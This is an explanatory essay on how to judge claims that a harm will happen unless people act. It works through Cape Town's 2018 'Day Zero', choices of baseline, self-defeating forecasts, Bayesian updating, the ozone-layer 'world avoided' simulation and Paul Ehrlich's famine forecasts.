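# How to evaluate claims that a bad outcome will happen by default

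## What a claim about the default outcome says and how it can be tested

A default claim is a claim that a bad outcome will, or probably will, happen unless someone intervenes. Scientists, officials and campaigners have made such claims about the ozone layer, famine, nuclear weapons, epidemics, the climate and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each is a forecast of what will happen if people do not take some action. Once they take it, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so default claims are harder to check than ordinary forecasts.

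Cape Town's water shortage of 2018 is an example. After a long drought, the city government had begun to publish an expected date for "Day Zero", when it would turn off most taps and residents would queue for water. On 18 January, Mayor Patricia de Lille gave 21 April as the likely date. DW's *Cape Town could run out of water by April* (2018) quotes her telling residents that the city had reached "a point of no return". On 7 March, Mmusi Maimane, leader of the city's governing party, announced that Day Zero was unlikely to arrive in 2018. Rain had not refilled the dams. The news site Daily Maverick gave as one reason for the change a fall in water use from over 600 million litres a day to around 520 million. It attributed the fall to tighter restrictions, higher tariffs, lower pressure in the pipes and saving by residents.

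Whether the January warning was mistaken depends on how one reads it. De Lille called Day Zero on 21 April "now very likely" (IOL, *Harsher #WaterCrisis measures*, 2018). Read as a plain forecast, this was a poor one, since the taps stayed on. But a city statement of 23 January brought the date forward to 12 April and added that residents could still push it back if they changed course (Politicsweb, *Non-water savers urged to join Team Cape Town water savers*, 2018). They did change course, so the outcome neither refutes nor confirms this conditional warning.

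### The claim as a conditional forecast

The second form is the one to evaluate. In full, it is "if group G does not do A, then harm X happens with probability p by date T." In Cape Town, G was the city's residents and A was a cut to 50 litres per person per day, the limit that applied from 1 February. T was first 21 April and later 12 April, and p was "very likely". X was Day Zero. Jones and Geffen (2017) explained in *Drought* that Day Zero would begin when the dams fell to 13.5% of capacity, and that water becomes hard to extract below 10%. Press reports that called Day Zero the day the taps run dry described a different event, because at 13.5% the city would decide to shut the taps while the dams still held some usable water.

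If G is vague, a claim that failed can be read as one that was never tested. In January, de Lille reported that 60% of residents were using more than 87 litres a day, the limit then in force. Suppose that by March most households had cut back but some had not. If the warning was "unless every resident saves", the claim was wrong, because some residents had not saved and Day Zero still did not come. If it was "unless enough residents save", the claim was not tested, because enough residents had saved.

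The same goes for A. A limit of 50 litres a day can be checked with a meter, but "change our current path", the city's wording, could cover almost any saving. A defender of the warning could count a small saving as the necessary action if the harm doesn't happen, and call the same saving too little if it does.

A claim that gives no number for p is hard to score from a single outcome. If a forecaster calls an outcome "very likely" and it doesn't happen, that should badly damage confidence in the forecaster if they meant 99%, but much less if they meant 60%, which leaves a 4 in 10 chance of a miss.

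Leaving out T is worse, because a claim without a date can never be shown to be wrong. A date that moves is less of a problem if the forecaster shows why. In early December 2017 the city's estimate for Day Zero was 20 May, which Jones and Geffen called "a moving target and obviously a rough estimate". The dams stood at 35% and had dropped one percentage point in the previous week, which was rainy. At that rate the 21.5 points left before Day Zero would last about 21 weeks. At 1.4 points a week they would last about 15, bringing the date forward by more than a month.

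To justify a call for action, one also needs to estimate the chance of X if G does A. If that chance is as high as p, A does not reduce the risk of X, even though the default claim is true. The default claim is also about what would happen if this particular group did not act, which can differ from how often harm comes to groups that do not act. For example, cities that do not ration water in a drought may be the ones with large reserves, so the fact that they avoided shortages would be weak evidence that a city without such reserves would avoid them too.

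### Three baselines

"If G does not do A" still leaves open what everyone does instead. The baseline is the description of what happens without the intervention, and analysts measure the intervention's effect against it. Three kinds recur in public argument:

- A no-response baseline is one in which nobody changes behaviour as the danger grows.
- A current-policy baseline keeps existing policies and adds no new ones.
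- An expected-response baseline includes the reactions that people, firms and governments would probably have anyway.

An invented city has 54,000 million litres of usable water and no rain due for 100 days. Its residents use 600 million litres a day. Under existing law, the water tariff will rise as dam levels fall, which alone would cut average use to 560 million litres a day. Residents who read about the falling levels would probably also fix leaks and stop watering lawns, cutting average use further, to 520 million. The council is considering a strict ration that would hold use at 450 million, whatever else happens.

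| Baseline | Daily use without the ration (million litres) | Days the water lasts | Dry before the rain? | Daily saving credited to the ration (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-response | 600 | 90 | Yes | 150 |
| Current-policy | 560 | 96 | Yes | 110 |
| Expected-response | 520 | 104 | No | 70 |

The claim "the city will run dry unless the council imposes the ration" is true on the first two baselines but false on the expected-response baseline, even though the dams, the weather and the ration are the same in each case. The ration also looks more than twice as effective when compared with the no-response baseline as when compared with the expected-response baseline.

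A no-response baseline is useful for showing how large the pressure on the dams is, and a current-policy baseline for showing a council what its existing rules will achieve. But a council that wants to know what will happen if it votes the ration down needs the expected-response baseline. A harm calculated on a no-response baseline is misleading if the audience takes it for a prediction. The expected-response baseline, however, requires a forecast of human behaviour, which is often the least certain part of the exercise. In this example the city gets through with less than four days' water to spare, so a modest error in the forecast about lawns and leaks would reverse the answer.

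Governments have written rules for choosing a baseline, because the apparent benefit of a regulation depends on it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023) told US federal agencies to measure benefits and costs against a "no-action baseline", a well-founded prediction of "the way the world would look" without the regulation, including any changes that analysts already expect. This baseline leaves out only the regulation being assessed. It still includes other responses, changes in markets, technology and population, and the degree to which firms actually comply with other rules. If analysts expect a harm to worsen or ease without the regulation, the baseline should reflect that.

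OMB also wanted agencies to include existing rules in the baseline, along with announced rules that they were reasonably certain would be finalised before the one being analysed. It encouraged agencies to consider the likely path of future policy, either in the main baseline or in a supplementary one. The official standard therefore falls between a current-policy baseline and an expected-response baseline. As with default claims generally, the baseline should exclude policy changes that the regulation itself would cause. Including them would treat some of the regulation's effects as things that would have happened without it.

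The 2023 edition is no longer in force. The White House (2025) ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 edition, which OMB did in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. But the core definition is older than the 2023 edition, in which OMB noted that the baseline "is (and has been)" the predicted state of the world without the policy.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines (EPA 2010) considered one baseline sufficient in most cases but asked for several when no single description of the world without the rule is reasonable, for example when nobody knows how far firms comply with existing rules. OMB insisted that analysts who use several baselines compare benefits with costs only on the same one. It also described a sign of confusion, in which the introduction to a regulation describes large effects but the analysis behind it finds minimal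 ones, and the two may be using different baselines. Readers of public warnings can look for the same mismatch between a headline and the study behind it.

In practice, analyses have often fallen short of these standards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored how well US agencies had handled the baseline in their analyses of 72 rules from 2008 to 2010. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four rules scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency had asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence. These figures are old, but trained analysts working under written instructions produced the analyses, and there is little reason to expect people to take more care in a speech or an opinion column.

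### Forecasts that defeat themselves

It is hard to say whether an expected-response baseline should include people's reactions to the warning itself. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how predictions affect what they predict. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, and depositors ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Merton observed that public predictions about human affairs become part of the situation and affect what follows, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. In his account, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and prompts behaviour that makes it come true.

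Warnings about a default outcome are more often self-defeating than self-fulfilling. A self-defeating forecast fails because people heard it and acted. Merton used a less common name for this, the "suicidal prophecy", in a single footnote that set it aside as outside the essay's subject.

Merton warned that the author of a self-fulfilling prophecy "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". When a forecast is self-defeating, critics can make the reverse error and cite the quiet outcome as proof that there was never any danger. Forecasters whose warnings were wrong can also claim that the warnings prevented the outcome. Settling the matter requires knowing what would have happened if people had acted differently. The bank in Merton's example was fictional, so he could stipulate that it would have survived without the rumour.

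Someone who calls a real forecast self-defeating is claiming that people changed their behaviour because of the forecast, and that this change prevented the harm. For Cape Town, the second claim can be checked by calculation, because the city measured both its dam levels and its water use, which fell by about 13%. The first claim is harder to test, because restrictions, tariffs and lower water pressure would have reduced use even among people who had never heard of Day Zero, and the mayor announced new restrictions together with the warning.

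Only the unconditional forecast can defeat itself in this way. When people save water, they make "Day Zero will come on 21 April" false, but they don't affect whether "Day Zero will come on 21 April unless people save water" is true.

### What an outcome can show

Suppose a default claim, H, is that the harm has a 90% chance of happening without action and a 10% chance with it. A rival hypothesis, R, is that the harm has a 10% chance either way, so the action is unnecessary. After we see what happened, we can use Bayes' rule to update the odds of H against R. We divide the probability of that outcome under H by its probability under R, then multiply the prior odds by the result. The last column below assumes that H and R each start at 50%.

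| What happens | Chance under H | Chance under R | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People act, no harm | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| People act, harm | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Nobody acts, no harm | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Nobody acts, harm | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If people act and no harm follows, that result had a 90% probability under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, so the result is not evidence about the default. An untreated case, meaning a country, firm, forest or AI model that did not get the intervention, is far more informative. If no harm occurs there, the odds shift 9 to 1 towards R, and a 50% prior on H falls to 10%.

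The even prior is only a convenience. Where a real prior should start, and who carries the burden of proof, are separate disputes.

The first row is completely uninformative only if H and R agree about what happens once people act. If people took only half-hearted measures, so that the harm still had a 30% chance under H, then a quiet outcome had a 70% chance under H and a 90% chance under R. Seeing one lowers an even prior on H to about 44%. A quiet outcome after a response plainly too weak for the danger described is therefore some evidence that the danger was smaller. A quiet outcome can also be strong evidence against fatalism. If the rival to H is that the harm has a 90% chance whatever anyone does, then action followed by safety favours H by 9 to 1. That result supports the remedy, and whether the harm would have come without it remains open only if one still takes R seriously.

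Untreated cases rarely match the case at issue perfectly, and the calculation can allow for this. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the untreated case is similar enough, and that a dissimilar case would have a 90% chance of escaping harm under either hypothesis. The untreated case then had a 50% chance of escaping harm under H and a 90% chance under R. Seeing it escape lowers a 50% prior on H to about 36%, rather than to the 10% that would follow if the cases were known to be similar.

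Merton relied on an untreated case in the same 1948 essay. White trade unionists justified excluding Black workers by saying that they broke strikes, which amounts to a default claim that Black workers would undermine the union if admitted. Merton answered that the exclusion itself had driven Black workers to strikebreaking by shutting them out of other jobs. As evidence, he noted that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted them. The unions that admitted Black workers may have been in industries with less conflict to begin with, but their record is direct evidence of what happens without exclusion, which the record of the closed unions could not provide.

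### The kinds of evidence that remain

Where people have acted everywhere, or where the date T still lies ahead, the outcome cannot settle the matter. Five kinds of evidence can still bear on the claim:

- A measured mechanism, such as the arithmetic of dam levels and daily use, can show that the harm is possible and roughly how fast it would come, but it cannot show that nothing would interrupt the process.
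- Untreated cases can show what happened where nobody intervened, but they cannot show that the case at issue would have gone the same way unless the two were alike in the respects that matter.
- The early part of the predicted trend can show that the harm is growing at about the expected rate, but it cannot show that the growth will continue, and rival forecasts often agree about the early part.
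- Models that researchers have tested on known data, ideally data they did not use to build them, can show that a method would have predicted the past, but they cannot show that it holds under conditions the data do not cover.
- The record of similar claims can supply a starting probability, given a defensible reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how often something of this kind happens), but it cannot show whether the present claim is an exception.

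If findings are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Two such findings that each favour H by 3 to 1 raise an even prior to 90%. But if the second finding is a model fitted to the same early trend that produced the first, it may add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 75%.

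## Ozone loss without a treaty

The effort to protect the ozone layer is probably the best-documented case of people acting on a default claim. The claim was that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy much of the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light unless governments limited them. It combines a chemical claim, that a given amount of CFCs will destroy a given amount of ozone, with an economic one, that without limits people would have kept releasing more and more of them. Chemists can measure the chemical effect, but the economic claim is a counterfactual, and the most striking figures for the disaster avoided depend on it.

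### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up. Almost nothing in the lower air reacts with CFCs, so they last long enough to drift up there, where strong ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Two reactions follow:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
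2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes loose again.

The chlorine can then destroy another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy thousands before it becomes part of a compound that doesn't react with ozone, usually hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate. Bromine, which comes partly from the halons in fire extinguishers, destroys ozone far more efficiently. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer …?*, a study of a world without CFC controls, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) counted each bromine atom as equal to 60 chlorine atoms.

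Over Antarctica, the harmless compounds release chlorine that destroys ozone. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits this gas into chlorine atoms. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so the chlorine destroys ozone through a different cycle. Two chlorine monoxide molecules combine, and sunlight breaks up the product, freeing the chlorine to destroy more ozone. This causes the ozone hole, a severe thinning of the ozone layer each southern spring.

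### From the first warning to the treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could deplete ozone. They based this on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, but nobody had observed any loss. Newman and colleagues recount that by 1979 the predicted loss was 15–18% if CFCs added 5.5 to 7.0 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere.

Diplomacy moved slowly. According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a UN conference adopted a plan of action in 1977 and treaty negotiations began in 1981. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring but not to cut anything. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about a third.

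No one had forecast this. Models at the time left out reactions on cloud particles and predicted a gradual loss, mostly at higher altitudes. The hole made the warning more urgent, but also showed that the theory behind it was incomplete. The decisive evidence came in August and September 1987, when research aircraft flew into the vortex and measured low ozone where chlorine monoxide was high. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before scientists had finished analysing the data from those flights.

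The first version of the Protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and it allowed developing countries to increase theirs for a time. Governments tightened the schedules in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, added more gases, and set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. "Without the treaty" can mean without any of these measures or only without the later amendments. Even with the original 50% cut, chlorine would have kept building up.

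### The "world avoided" simulation

Newman and colleagues calculated what would have happened with no controls. Their model divided the atmosphere into cells of 2° latitude by 2.5° longitude, with 55 layers up to 80 km, and followed 35 trace gases. Ozone, temperature and wind could affect one another. Michael Prather and colleagues had simulated a similar world in 1996, but with fixed winds. They stopped when global ozone loss reached 10%, because a loss that large would have changed the winds.

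The team ran the model on four kinds of input. One run used observed CFC levels and sea temperatures, one used the best estimates of future levels under the treaty, and one held chlorine at its 1960 level. In the fourth, the "world avoided", production of CFCs and related gases grew by 3% a year from 1974 to 2065.

The run with observed inputs was a test of the model's accuracy. It reproduced past ozone well, though total ozone was slightly too high and the Antarctic vortex was too cold and lasted too long. The model's chlorine was also close to satellite measurements, which showed about 3.6 parts per billion in the upper stratosphere in 2006, falling by 0.8% a year. In the model's run of the future under the treaty, chlorine peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and fell at the same rate.

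In the world avoided, global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Shortly before 2040, the global average fell below 220 Dobson units, the level that marks the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. The Arctic also had a hole by 2020. In the 2050s, the stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the ozone-destroying reactions seen over Antarctica, and ozone in the lower part of that layer fell almost to zero in six years. By 2065, the midsummer noon sun in northern mid-latitudes would have caused a perceptible sunburn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

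The check gives less support to the simulation's later results. Newman and colleagues measured the total threat to ozone as chlorine plus weighted bromine. In reality this peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion around 2002. In the simulation it reached 11.5 by 2020 and 29.6 by 2050, nearly seven times the highest level in the check. A simpler, differently designed model gave similar losses after 2000 and the same tropical collapse, which is reassuring, though any two such models draw on much the same laboratory measurements. The team also set ground-level CFC concentrations in advance, so these did not reflect how the simulation's faster circulation would have broken CFCs down sooner. The losses late in the run may therefore be somewhat too high.

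### The growth rate

These checks don't test the 3% growth rate, because it was an input. The rate was cautious by the standards of the time. CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974, and Prather's team had assumed 5–7%. The rate mostly affects when a given loss occurs. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be nearly 15 times its 1974 level. At 6% it would reach that level by 2020, and at 12% by about 1998.

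Estimates of when chlorine would reach a given level vary just as widely. Prather's scenario reached 9 parts per billion in about 2002, and the 3% scenario reached it in the upper stratosphere in about 2019. Olaf Morgenstern and colleagues, in a 2008 study that simulated the same level, expected it in about 2030. All three groups found serious ozone loss at about 9 parts per billion, but their dates for reaching that level span about 28 years.

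In the simulation, ozone fell roughly in a straight line as chlorine and bromine rose, so readers who doubt the growth rate can pick a chlorine level they find believable and read off the loss. Newman and colleagues recommended using the run this way because nobody can know how high CFC levels would have gone.

### Would people have cut CFCs anyway?

The scenario is a pure no-response baseline because it assumes that nobody reacts for 91 years, although its growth rate is below the historical trend. It also removes the 1974 warning, so CFC makers and users never learn of the danger. The difference between the simulated world and the real one is therefore the combined effect of the science, the public reaction, national laws and the treaty. Newman and colleagues nevertheless offered the scenario as a baseline for judging international agreements, and crediting the whole difference to the Montreal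 Protocol overstates the treaty's effect.

The years from 1974 to 1987 are a better guide to a world without a treaty, because people had been warned but faced no binding international limits. American consumers bought fewer CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Figures that manufacturers compiled for the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study, an industry research programme, show that combined production of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982. Production then grew by roughly 5% a year and was back near its 1974 level by 1987, whereas steady growth of 3% a year from 1974 would have put it 47% above that level.

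This record supports both sides. People did respond without a treaty, and for 13 years their response offset the growth assumed in the simulation. But cutting CFCs in spray cans was the easy part. Other uses kept growing afterward, and use of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, grew quickly throughout. Even flat production would have been unsafe, because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 about 100. At 1987 rates of release, both would have kept accumulating for decades.

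Some economists have argued that the first cuts under the Protocol would have happened without it. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, started from the theory of public goods. Every country benefits when one country cuts its emissions, but a self-interested country cuts only until the next cut would cost it more than it gains. Richer countries can be expected to value protection more and to cut more. Sandler and Murdoch found that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in cuts in the late 1980s. They concluded that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The same test gave a different result for a European treaty on sulphur, which they attributed to sulphur falling more heavily on some countries than on others.

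Murdoch and Sandler published a version of the argument in 1997, reporting that cuts rose almost in a straight line with national income. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that most of their emissions data were estimates, filled in where countries had reported nothing. These estimates overstated the cuts and seemed to create the link with income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures countries had reported to the UN, the straight-line relationship did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler defended their work in a short reply in the same journal, whose title referred to "behavioral and data concerns".

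Wagner's objection removes much of the statistical support for the claim that the cuts were voluntary, but it does not show that the treaty caused them. The test was weak anyway, because the Protocol limited developed countries and gave developing countries a grace period. If governments had cut purely to meet its terms, or to prepare for them, richer countries would still have made larger cuts. The dispute also covers only the first, modest targets. Even if rich countries would have made those cuts without the treaty, that is little reason to think that all countries would have gone on to the near-total phase-out that later amendments required and a shared fund helped pay for.

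A later reaction is also likely. Even with no warning in 1974, the British station in Antarctica would have recorded the collapse of its October ozone, and it is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for another 45 years as a hole opened over the Arctic. If they had acted only in time to hold chlorine and bromine at the simulation's 2020 level, more than two and a half times the real peak, the loss would have been about 17% of global ozone instead of 67%. That loss would also have been slow to reverse. The World Meteorological Organization bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that, in the real atmosphere, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since come only about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole.

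### Where the limits failed or did not apply

Every state has joined the treaty, so no country outside it is available for comparison. The closest substitutes are lapses in compliance and uses that the treaty exempts.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that world emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter after 2012. The treaty had required all countries to stop producing the gas by 2010, and they had reported almost no production for years. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators should have been shrinking, so somebody was making the gas again. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their level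 before the rise.

The episode is evidence that CFCs had not simply become obsolete. More than 20 years after the first controls, some manufacturers still found CFC-11 worth making when they expected not to be caught. But the increase, about 13,000 tonnes a year, was only a few percent of CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s, and people who break a ban are not a fair sample of how everyone would behave without one. The treaty itself may have added to the incentive, because by then it was also restricting HCFC-141b, a common replacement for CFC-11 in foam.

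The Protocol allows factories to use ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this feedstock would escape, and that continuing emissions are now slowing the recovery. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the official assessment of 2022 had already found larger emissions than expected from some feedstock CFCs. Voluntary restraint has evidently not kept emissions as low as negotiators assumed, though leaks from chemical plants are weak evidence of whether households and refrigerator makers would have given up CFCs without a treaty.

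Air measurements revealed the CFC-11 problem when official reports had not, so detecting the next lapse will depend on where the instruments are. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South, at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on how to run them.

### Recovery and the verdict on the claim

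The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported new research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. The next assessment's executive summary is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists the full report for the end of 2026.

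Single years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 Antarctic hole, by one measure of missing ozone, peaked more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributed its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and noted that ozone in the hole was still less depleted than in the worst years of the early 2000s. Neither year proves that the treaty has worked or failed, because the difference between them mostly reflects the weather.

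The chemical part of the default claim is about as secure as a forecast of this kind can be. If CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, severe ozone loss would have followed. The 17% loss projected for 2020 deserves more confidence than the 67% projected for 2065, which depends on conditions far outside anything scientists have observed. The economic part, that production would have kept growing at that rate, is much weaker. "Without the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065" is true only if several generations would have ignored a danger that measurements, and eventually skin damage, would have made obvious. The evidence does support the claim that without binding limits chlorine would have risen well above its real peak, and that the damage would have been deeper and lasted decades longer. Nobody has shown how much deeper, because that depends on when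 governments would have acted instead.

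## Famine and resource collapse without population control

Campaigners for the ozone layer got the limits on CFCs that they asked for, but most governments never adopted population control in the form that the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich called for in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The mass famine he forecast did not follow. Four years later, *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study of the world economy, warned that continued growth would end in collapse within a century. The date Ehrlich gave for his main forecast has passed, while most of the period that the computer study covered still lies ahead, though critics often treat the two as a single failed prophecy.

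### What Ehrlich forecast

Ehrlich made two claims on his opening page. The first was that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". This is a forecast rather than a default claim, because it allows for no action that would prevent the harm. The second claim was conditional and concerned the longer term. He wrote that programmes to grow more food could save many lives, but would provide only "a stay of execution" unless they were accompanied by successful population control.

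He used "population control" to mean regulating the number of people to suit society as a whole, not just individual families. He hoped that incentives and penalties would be enough in the United States, but he supported compulsion if voluntary methods failed. He did not say when famine would come if countries grew more food without controlling their populations, so a defender of the conditional claim can always say that the famine is still coming.

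Elsewhere in the book he was less certain about dates. He wrote that pessimists expected massive famines possibly by the early 1970s and certainly by the early 1980s, while optimists expected existing levels of misery to last perhaps two more decades. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. He also sketched three scenarios, two of which ended in nuclear war. He called them "just possibilities, not predictions", so it would be unfair to score them as forecasts, but he did offer them as examples of the kinds of disaster that would occur. The one he called cheerful assumed that as many as half a billion people would starve.

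Ehrlich's forecast of famine rested on judgements about human behaviour at least as much as on arithmetic. He considered the likely responses and judged that they would fail. New varieties of wheat and rice were hopeful signs, in his view, but nobody could yet evaluate their potential. He thought family planning did not work because it helped couples have the number of children they wanted, and they wanted too many. Birth rates had fallen in Taiwan and South Korea, but he credited industrialisation and thought it foolish to count on the same elsewhere. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* describes his method as projecting trends from "current, constant, unmodified behavior", which is not quite right, because it would mean his baseline assumed no response.

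### Famine, food and births since 1968

Stephen Devereux's survey *Famine in the Twentieth Century* (2000) puts famine deaths in the 1970s at a few million, most of them in Bangladesh and Cambodia. Ehrlich's figure was too high by a factor of about 50 or more. He had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*. The same article reports that calories per person have risen by 24% while the population has more than doubled. Fertility has dropped from about five births per woman to about 2.2, by UN estimates.

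India provides a closer test, because Ehrlich quoted experts who made specific forecasts about it. Louis Bean gave odds of two to one that Indian grain production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years. Official figures show a harvest of 99.5 million tonnes in 1969–70 and 108 million the year after. Ehrlich added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient by 1971, "if ever". Raymond Ewell could not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980. By then India had added some 175 million, and in 1980–81 it harvested about 130 million tonnes and imported very little.

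### Does adaptation count as intervention?

A defender of Ehrlich's warning might reply that it was never tested because people acted, with farmers planting better seeds and couples having fewer children. Whether this defense works depends on which action Ehrlich said was needed and on what people were already doing when he gave the warning.

Ehrlich's prediction of famine in the 1970s failed because his forecast of food supply was wrong, not because fewer births reduced the pressure on food. He quoted a doubling time of 37 years, which implies that world population would grow by 25% between 1968 and 1980, and it did.

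Supply grew largely because of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice together with fertiliser and irrigation. This took deliberate effort: the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began breeding the wheat in the 1940s, and fear of famine helped attract funding for later work. In 1945, it would have been reasonable to claim that Asia would go hungry by default unless somebody bred better grain. But India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966, and by 1968 the new varieties were already in the fields. A baseline should include responses that people are already making, unless the claim names that response as the missing action. Ehrlich named population control as the missing action, so his baseline should have included the new grain.

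Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003) that without the new seed varieties, people in developing countries would have had 13–14% fewer calories each in 2000. That would have meant a great deal more hunger. But calorie supply per person in those countries had actually risen by about a quarter since 1970, so the average would still have been above its 1970 level. This is partly because their model includes expected responses to a smaller harvest, with food prices rising and farmers elsewhere planting more land.

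Lower fertility matters more for the later decades. If the population had kept doubling every 37 years, it would now be about 10.5 billion instead of 8.3 billion. Governments and charities ran family-planning programmes in many countries during this time. The best evidence on their effect comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, where health workers began taking contraceptives and advice to women's homes in about half of 141 villages in 1977. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz (2007) found that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in those villages than in the others, and that the gap lasted until 1996. But fertility also fell steeply in the villages without home visits.

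Other evidence suggests that most of the decline would have happened without such programmes. In Brazil, fertility fell from about six births per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than two by the 2010s, although the national government never ran a campaign to reduce births. Lant Pritchett (1994) found that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. The programmes seem to have sped up a change that was mostly an expected response to schooling, falling child mortality and rising incomes.

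The kind of compulsion Ehrlich had in mind was rarer. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) criticised a tribute published after Ehrlich's death for leaving out his support for coercive sterilisation in India. The Indian government carried out such a campaign during the Emergency of 1975–77, sterilising about eight million people in one year, and voters then removed it from office. China pressed couples to have fewer children throughout the 1970s and imposed its one-child policy around 1980. The world is therefore not a clean test of what happens without population control, but most countries never tried it in Ehrlich's sense, and famine did not spread through them either.

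The verdict on Ehrlich depends on which of these responses one counts:

| What counts as the intervention | Did it happen? | Verdict on "mass famine unless it happens" |
|---|---|---|
| Population control, as Ehrlich defined it | In China, and briefly in India | Wrong for the 1970s and 1980s |
| Any fall in fertility | Too late to affect the 1970s | Wrong for the 1970s; untested for later decades |
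| The Green Revolution | Yes, and it had begun before 1968 | Untested, though Ehrlich did not make this claim |

His unconditional forecast fails in every row, since he had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

### Ehrlich's later defence

Forty years after the book, Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly, in *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, that the Green Revolution and similar advances had been "more successful than we expected". He was conceding that he had underestimated these advances, but his remark doesn't show that the action he had called for averted the famine.

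He also argued that the predicted deaths had occurred. According to Wikipedia's article, he suggested in 2009 that 200–300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. But that total covers hunger and related disease over four decades, while his forecast was of famine in one. It amounts to about 5–7 million deaths a year, and the 1968 book had already cited an estimate that five million Indian children died of malnutrition annually. At that rate, India alone would have reached 205 million deaths by 2009 without any worsening. These deaths are a terrible and continuing harm, but the total is not evidence of the surge he forecast.

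A better defence is that the Green Revolution only delayed famine. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, called it "a breathing space" in his 1970 Nobel lecture and thought it could feed people for three decades if fully carried out. He warned that the success would not last unless population growth slowed. Growth did slow, so nobody knows whether he was right. Unlike Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s, Borlaug's warning included both a condition and a rough date.

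### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether resources would become scarcer. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each. He would win if their prices, adjusted for inflation, were higher in September 1990 than in September 1980. All five prices fell while world population grew by 800 million (Marketplace, 2025), and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

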